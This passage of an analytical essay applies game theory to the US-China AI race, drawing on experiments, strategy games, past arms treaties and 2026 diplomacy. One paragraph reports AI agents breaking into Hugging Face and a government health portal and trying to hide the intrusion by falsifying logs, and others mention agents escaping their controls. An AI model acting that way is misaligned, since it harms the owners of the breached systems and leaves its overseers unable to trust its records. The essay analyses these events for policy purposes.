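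Cooperation also depended on whether students played one game or many. In a game with a required trust of 62%, only 20% of students chose stag in the last round when they played it alongside 15 other games. When other students played only that game, cooperation rose with experience to a high level. Dal Bó and colleagues also pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants and found that, in games where hare was the safer choice, some sessions reached complete cooperation by the eighth round and others had none. The students in these experiments couldn't talk to each other before choosing, unlike Barrett and Dannenberg's groups or two governments negotiating a treaty.

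*To Catch a Stag* (Jagau, 2024) finds that the appeal of the better outcome affects choices independently of which move is safer. A government might therefore respond to the benefits of mutual restraint even when racing is safer. *Coordination and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2025) reports that people who choose stag are more likely to cooperate in repeated games, so the outcome between two states may depend partly on who leads them.

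### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han paired online participants as rival companies in a technological competition. Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the task. In each round, a player moved forward one step by choosing safe development or 1.5 steps by choosing unsafe development. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

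Winners risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The rounds also paid small sums, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. A single round is therefore Deadlock, since P is above R. Once the prize and the setback are included, the game depends on the maximum risk. These are the payoffs for players who make the same choice in every round:

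| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 56% |

Raising the risk from 60% to 90% lowers the required trust from 68% to 3%, so players should have been much more willing to choose safe development, but they weren't. One of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions therefore failed. An older model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) had also predicted a difference. In that model, when unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, competitors act unsafely against their common interest if the risk is between 33% and 78%, but act safely if it is higher.

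The table may make safe development look more attractive than it was, because players could change their choices from round to round. A player who chose unsafe development once in nine rounds would beat a consistently safe rival by half a step. Even if the maximum risk were 90%, that player would win the whole prize instead of half, with a 10% chance of a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han find that always choosing safe development is never an equilibrium once players can switch between rounds. As with the poker chips, a small departure from restraint added little danger, but here it could also win the whole race.

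The setback also fell only on the winner. At the highest risk, a player could earn more by deliberately staying slightly behind, but this would not protect a state from an AI system that harmed every state. If one setback had wiped out both players' earnings, the required trust would have been 71% instead of 68% at a risk of 60%, and 12% instead of 3% at a risk of 90%. Han and colleagues likewise report that sharing the setback doesn't change their model's results.

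The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals. Players' odds of choosing unsafe development were roughly twice as high when a rival had just chosen it. Matching the rival makes sense in an assurance game, but it is also a common strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the pattern doesn't show which game the players thought they were in.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Falling behind was linked to unsafe choices when both players had just acted safely, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. When the player had just acted unsafely and the rival safely, the estimate had the opposite sign. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed.

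Attitudes to risk had little or no detectable effect on behavior in any of these experiments. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that risk-averse students behaved differently, a payment method meant to remove the effect of risk attitudes changed little in the stag hunts, and a test of willingness to gamble didn't predict unsafe choices in the AI race. A cautious leader may therefore be no more likely to show restraint than a bold one who expects the rival to hold back.

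### Simulated governments

Strategy games give players more choices than experiments with only two options. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies, mostly American and Chinese, competing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, but cooperation was hard and usually came about only when governments intervened. Deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety. Companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally.

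Some of this fits an assurance game in which mistrust prevented cooperation, but players who secretly preferred to race would also sign agreements and break them. The games more directly support Katzke and Futerman's claim that a lone racer would risk military attack. Races often ended with the losing side using force to stop the winner from deploying its system. The facilitators also came to believe that a good outcome often depends on an agreement that guarantees each side's autonomy. In the running example, such a guarantee would raise the value of second place and so reduce the gain from speed.

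These games are weak evidence about how real governments would behave. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators rather than counts of what happened in each game. The designers built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so it is no surprise that players raced. Players also didn't have to face the consequences of their choices. The games are more useful for identifying moves that a payoff table leaves out, such as stealing a rival's model, than for estimating how often states would make them.

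### A ban without inspectors

Like uncontrolled AI, biological weapons can harm the country that releases them, because a contagious disease can spread back to it. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Both countries then joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

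American officials feared an epidemic, but they also worried that cheap biological weapons would give weaker countries a means of mass killing. Because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, it had little to lose by giving up biological weapons unilaterally. Its situation was therefore closer to a game in which restraint is best whatever the rival does than to an assurance game.

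The Soviet Union used the treaty as cover for a huge weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that hid much of the programme. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but equipment for making vaccines looks much like equipment for making weapons. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and outside experts disagreed for years about the cause. The strongest evidence came from an insider, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

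One explanation is that the Soviet Union would have ended its biological weapons program if it had trusted the United States. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues didn't believe Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. If distrust was the reason, inspections of American laboratories might have helped. The other explanation is that the Soviet Union wanted the weapons whatever the United States did, and expected to get away with keeping them.

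Alibek's story gives some support to the second explanation. He visited American sites in 1991, concluded that the United States had no offensive programme, and soon resigned. According to him, his superiors still wanted to report that such a programme existed. This is one defector's account of a collapsing state, but it suggests that at least part of the Soviet establishment didn't want reassurance. Such a faction could have kept the programme going against the country's interest.

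The Soviet programme continued for more than a decade after the Sverdlovsk accident, which is also hard to reconcile with the hope that a disaster at home would persuade a government to stop. But anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so officials could treat the accident as a local failure. The smallpox work is stronger evidence against relying on shared danger to restrain governments, because an escaped strain could have spread throughout the Soviet Union. The leadership either didn't believe this would happen or considered the risk worth taking.

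### A ban with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had much stricter verification. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had begun deploying a new missile of this kind, the SS-20, in the 1970s, which alarmed Western Europe. NATO responded by starting to deploy American missiles in 1983. Soviet leaders feared that one of these, the Pershing II, could strike before they had time to react. With so little warning, either side might also mistake a false alarm for an attack and start a nuclear war.

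That danger was shared, but like most dangers of an arms race, it lowered the payoff from mutual arming (P) more than the payoff from arming alone (T). When the Soviet Union had the advantage, it acted as though it preferred arming alone to mutual restraint (R). In 1981, before NATO had deployed its missiles, President Reagan proposed that neither side have any, and Moscow refused. It accepted a similar bargain only after NATO had deployed its own. A prisoner's dilemma in which each side can retaliate explains this sequence better than an assurance game does.

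Retaliation alone doesn't explain the terms Gorbachev accepted. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles to the United States' 846, and Moscow admitted foreign inspectors to sites it had long kept secret. These were costly signals of the kind Kydd describes, and they suggest that Gorbachev valued mutual restraint more than his predecessors had. The assurance model therefore explains the final agreement better than it explains the refusal in 1981. But the Soviet economy was also weak, and Gorbachev might have accepted the same terms to save money. His preferences, NATO's bargaining position and the available verification all changed within a few years, so we can't tell from the record which change was decisive.

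The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was unusually easy to verify. It banned a whole class of missiles, so finding even one undeclared missile would give inspectors evidence of a violation. Inspectors made short-notice visits and kept permanent watch outside one missile plant in each country. At the Soviet plant, in Votkinsk, they had to distinguish banned SS-20s from a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. They could do this by examining what left the plant, without learning everything about the Soviet armed forces. It would be harder for inspectors to find a forbidden training run among ordinary AI work.

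The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. If the accusation was correct, Russia no longer preferred mutual restraint to arming alone. Its leaders had complained that the treaty did not bind China and other countries with similar missiles, so the game had grown from two players to several. Continued inspections might have deterred Russia, but inspectors at one factory could have missed a cruise missile built elsewhere. American officials dated the first tests to the late 2000s, about five years before the public accusation. In Gan's scenarios, a country that secretly resumed AI development would catch up with a paused leader in only 4 to 12 months.

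## Applying the test to the United States and China

The United States and China have no treaty limiting AI. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue about AI, to set up a channel for warning each other about accidents and, according to President Trump, to adopt "joint guardrails" that nobody had yet described. Both were still racing, which fits either game, so we have to look at what each government fears, hopes to win and believes about its rival.

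### What the two governments fear

After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters on 20 November that the problem with "super intelligence", or SI, his name for AI, was that "it may be too super" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He also told them that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). The first remark suggests that racing alone would be dangerous, and the second that it would be worth a great deal. He told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it destroyed trillions of dollars of value. There he at least weighed the danger against the prize, and set a limit on what he would give up for safety.

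None of these remarks mentions extinction or an AI system that its makers can't control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump calling the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". A leader who meant that literally would rate the shared loss as low. Still, his position changed. In September he was reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, but two months later he announced joint ones.

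Xi's language comes closer to expressing a fear of losing control. At the White House in September he said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, which HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* summarises, repeats the phrase and adds that the two should coordinate to prevent security risks from AI. But the phrase is general enough to cover military robots or ordinary regulation. A state that is behind in AI also has a reason to talk like this whatever it believes, because it can catch up more easily if the leading state slows down.

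Trump and David Sacks, one of his AI advisers, have both said that China doesn't want to slow down. Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Sacks said that China had "already rejected" a slower pace, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Both men were arguing against a slowdown at the time, so their statements aren't strong evidence. China's foreign ministry spokesman neither offered a slowdown nor ruled one out when a reporter asked whether talks with Washington were a sufficient framework for governing AI. He said that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was willing to keep talking, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

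Actions that require a country to give something up are better evidence. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes two such policies. American officials have used export controls to decide which American models the public may use and which are restricted to approved customers. Chinese companies have usually let anyone download their models, but China is moving towards keeping the most capable ones closed. Both policies limit what a country's own companies can sell.

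However, MacCarthy traces these policies at least partly to fear of the other country. American officials suspected that Chinese users would turn American models against American infrastructure, and Chinese leaders have the same worry in reverse. Restricting who can use a finished model also doesn't slow the training of the next one. Each government shows some signs of worrying about its own systems as well. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) notes that a Chinese technical committee published a realistic assessment of the weaknesses of Chinese models. It also reports that the Trump administration was considering a government review of new models before release, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos raised security concerns.

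### How the governments read the accidents of 2026

The accidents of 2026 gave both governments more concrete evidence than a survey. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Because the systems that escaped were American, Washington had reason to doubt its own laboratories, while Beijing could take the accidents as proof that the United States was careless.

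In a November interview that Frudd quotes, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The Hugging Face attack contradicts the first claim. If Bessent believes it anyway, he has the kind of confidence in American engineers that can turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. He may only have been making a case on television. A week and a half earlier he had described the risks as shared, so we can't tell from his public statements which view guides American policy.

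The accidents seem to have shaped what the two governments are discussing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the planned warning channel. But that would be a response to the last accident, and warning the other government after an agent escapes is a much smaller step than slowing the work that led to the escape.

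Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, though VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Such an agreement would cover only how armed forces use AI, so even if both sides kept to it, loss of control could still begin in a laboratory the military doesn't supervise. It would mostly make a mutual race slightly safer, without reducing either side's temptation to race while the other holds back.

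### What a leader and a laggard each want

Trump told Fox News that the United States was leading "by a lot". The columnist Andreas Kluth writes in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that Trump believes it leads "by a nose". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States has an advantage, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. These are impressions, as is the six-month lag in the scenario that Gan borrowed for his model. The two countries also have partly different goals. According to the Associated Press, American companies are pursuing the most advanced models with the best chips, while China is pursuing wide adoption of cheaper, open models.

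Whether the lead is narrow or large could decide which game the United States and China are in. In Roussel and colleagues' model, trust is the main problem only between close rivals. If the United States has a clear lead, it would hold back whenever China did, but China might keep racing anyway. More inspections in China or warmer relations wouldn't solve that, because China would have to fear the danger more or value winning less.

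The leaders' public statements are the opposite of what the model predicts. Trump, whose country is ahead, talks about winning, while Xi, whose country is behind, talks about control. Each may be saying what suits his position, or the model may leave out something that matters to Washington, such as dominance for its own sake. The model deserves little weight here because it assumes that both governments see the same danger.

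An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer such a race is, because two states that reach powerful AI at about the same time keep the existing balance of power. That fits the model's result for close rivals, although Gan finds that close rivals also have the least time to respond to a breakout. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), also in Lawfare, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

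The running example shows why the terms matter so much. Let the shared loss be 24, and suppose that China would have a 40% chance of coming first if it raced while the United States held back. Racing alone is then worth 28 to it. Compare that with two possible agreements:

| What the agreement offers China | Value of restraint | Value of racing alone | Shared loss above which China prefers restraint |
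|---|---|---|---|
| A slower race, with a 20% chance of coming first | 36 | 28 | 16 |
| Second place for good | 20 | 28 | 32 |

The danger is the same in both rows, but China would comply with only the first agreement. If the United States insisted on freezing its lead, it could therefore create a prisoner's dilemma for China that the danger alone would not create.

Salib's remedy is to threaten China's trade. In the second row, a penalty of more than 8 for racing would make restraint the better choice. Sharing the benefits of AI could also work if it raised the value of second place from 20 to more than 40. But a threat works only if restraint removes it. In the weeks around the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Beijing called this economic coercion, according to WPXI's *China pushes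 back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Such limits may slow China down, but if they stay in place whatever China does, they give it no reason to hold back and some reason to think that Washington wants it to stay second.

### What the dialogue has done for trust

The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, mainly its military uses. Their September 2026 summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. But the White House and China's State Council each issued an almost identical paragraph on AI, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two side by side. Both paragraphs announce a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another session in or by November, but neither commits either government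 to slow AI development.

On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the two sides had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Three days after that, Trump announced the joint guardrails without giving details. In Shenzhen the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in December.

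The incident channel could make a government's fear easier to believe than speeches do, because a government that reports an accident admits a weakness. But much depends on which accidents it has to report. If an agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers, China may find out without American help, so Beijing would learn little from the alert about how worried Washington is. It would learn much more from an alert about an agent that escaped its controls but never got out of an American laboratory. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution includes unexpected behaviour during research among the possible incidents, while her colleague Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report accidents and then agree with the other on a threshold.

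The channel would not show whether either state was racing, which the adviser David Sacks says Washington can't know. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News. That is a fair description of 2026, because neither country has admitted the other's inspectors, but verification is possible, at least for declared data centres. Without inspections, restraint takes a lot of trust, and Sacks evidently has very little, since he talks about handing China "the whole ball game".

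Samm Sacks, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, set a lower standard before the September summit. She thought a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, and that Trump and Xi needed only to make political room by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. By that standard, the autumn was a modest success. The two leaders now say publicly that the danger is a matter for both of them, which makes it a little harder for either to dismiss it later, but this falls far short of assuring each that the other would stop.

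### Restraint among the companies

American AI companies faced a small version of the same problem in September. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower improvement of the best models. Within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, as Connor Martin recounts in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI posted that Amodei was right.

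The one pledge that OpenAI matched was to let evaluators see inside the company. Amodei also proposed that companies coordinate their pace and that countries cooperate, but those steps need partners, and Anthropic did not take them alone. Admitting evaluators first makes sense in an assurance game, because they could later confirm that both companies had slowed down. But a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by slowing down, so the pledges are only weak evidence that either company would slow down.

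Connor Martin says that the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. That describes an assurance game, since in a prisoner's dilemma assurance would not be enough to make them slow down. The money at stake might make it a real prisoner's dilemma. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint. The more money a company would give up by slowing down, the more it has to fear the danger before restraint is worthwhile. Altman did say that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, which is a costlier signal than agreeing with an essay.

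Unlike states, companies have a government that could inspect them all and punish any that cheated, but only within one country. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China and say the United States must protect its lead, though they also call for cooperation with China on safety. If the American companies slowed down together, the US government would still have to decide what to do about the Chinese ones.

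### Where the opposed readings part

Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) make the most direct case for restraint in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, where they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. This is true only if each state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone (R > T). Even then, it would not follow that a state should hold back when it doubts that its rival will. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) is relevant to that doubt because Martin and Kelly argue there that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also makes restraint depend on confidence that the other side is constrained, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes in place of trust.

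Sacks objects to the second step. He claims that China would cheat undetected and that the United States would lose everything. These claims concern trust, detection and the danger of restraining alone, so he could accept every payoff in an assurance game and still want to race. Engineers could test inspection methods to narrow his disagreement with Martin and Kelly over verification.

An article on the website China-US Focus calls the rivalry a prisoner's dilemma. Its evidence is that Trump dropped the Biden administration's rules and put national interest and speed first. But he did this while China was developing AI too, so it doesn't show that Washington would race even if Beijing stopped. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins is better evidence that it would, if he means it.

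Kluth tries several games. He explains the prisoner's dilemma by saying that the two sides would do better to cooperate if they could trust each other, which again is closer to the stag hunt. He then finds Chicken a better fit, borrowing Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. In Chicken, a state would rather hold back alone than join a race (S > P). Officials in Washington talk as if they would rather race. This is only weak evidence against Chicken, because a state playing Chicken would say the same thing to make the other side back down.

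Babic and Wong (Fortune, 2026) see a stag hunt, but for a reason other than loss of control. Part of their "stag" is preventing mistakes, such as overestimating the other side's threat or using AI recklessly in a conflict. Like most dangers of an arms race, these mistakes do little to make racing alone less attractive.

The main disagreement about payoffs, then, is over what Washington or Beijing would do if it knew for certain that the other had stopped. No one has seen that happen. The answer depends partly on whether a halt could last. Connor Martin describes a fatalistic belief in the AI industry that someone will eventually build whatever can be built, and says this is why its leaders talk about pacing the technology rather than pausing it. A government that shares this belief would still have a reason to race, for fear of losing, even if its rival had stopped.

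### The conditions in December 2026

A condition in this table counts as met only if it holds for both states. The marks are judgements based on the public record, and secret intelligence could change several of them.

| Condition | Mark | What would change the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Both leaders acknowledge that AI endangers both countries | Met, in words | Either leader disowns the autumn statements |
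| Each government fears the race more than it values the speed | Unknown | A government halts a large training run at home and accepts the cost |
| Each fears its own systems as well as its rival's | Unknown | A government reports an escape in its own laboratory that nobody outside knew about |
| Each can stop its own companies | Unknown | A leading company obeys an order to stop training |
| An agreement on offer would not fix China in second place | Unmet | Washington offers to ease chip limits or share benefits in return for restraint |
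| Each knows that the other is afraid | Unmet | The two governments publish a joint assessment of the risk |
| Each is confident enough that the other would hold back | Unmet | Both keep a short, limited pause that the other can check |
| Each could detect a breakout in time to respond | Unmet | Both admit inspectors to declared data centres, and trial searches find hidden ones |
| The incident channel works | Unknown | The governments name its staff, agree on a threshold and exchange a real alert |
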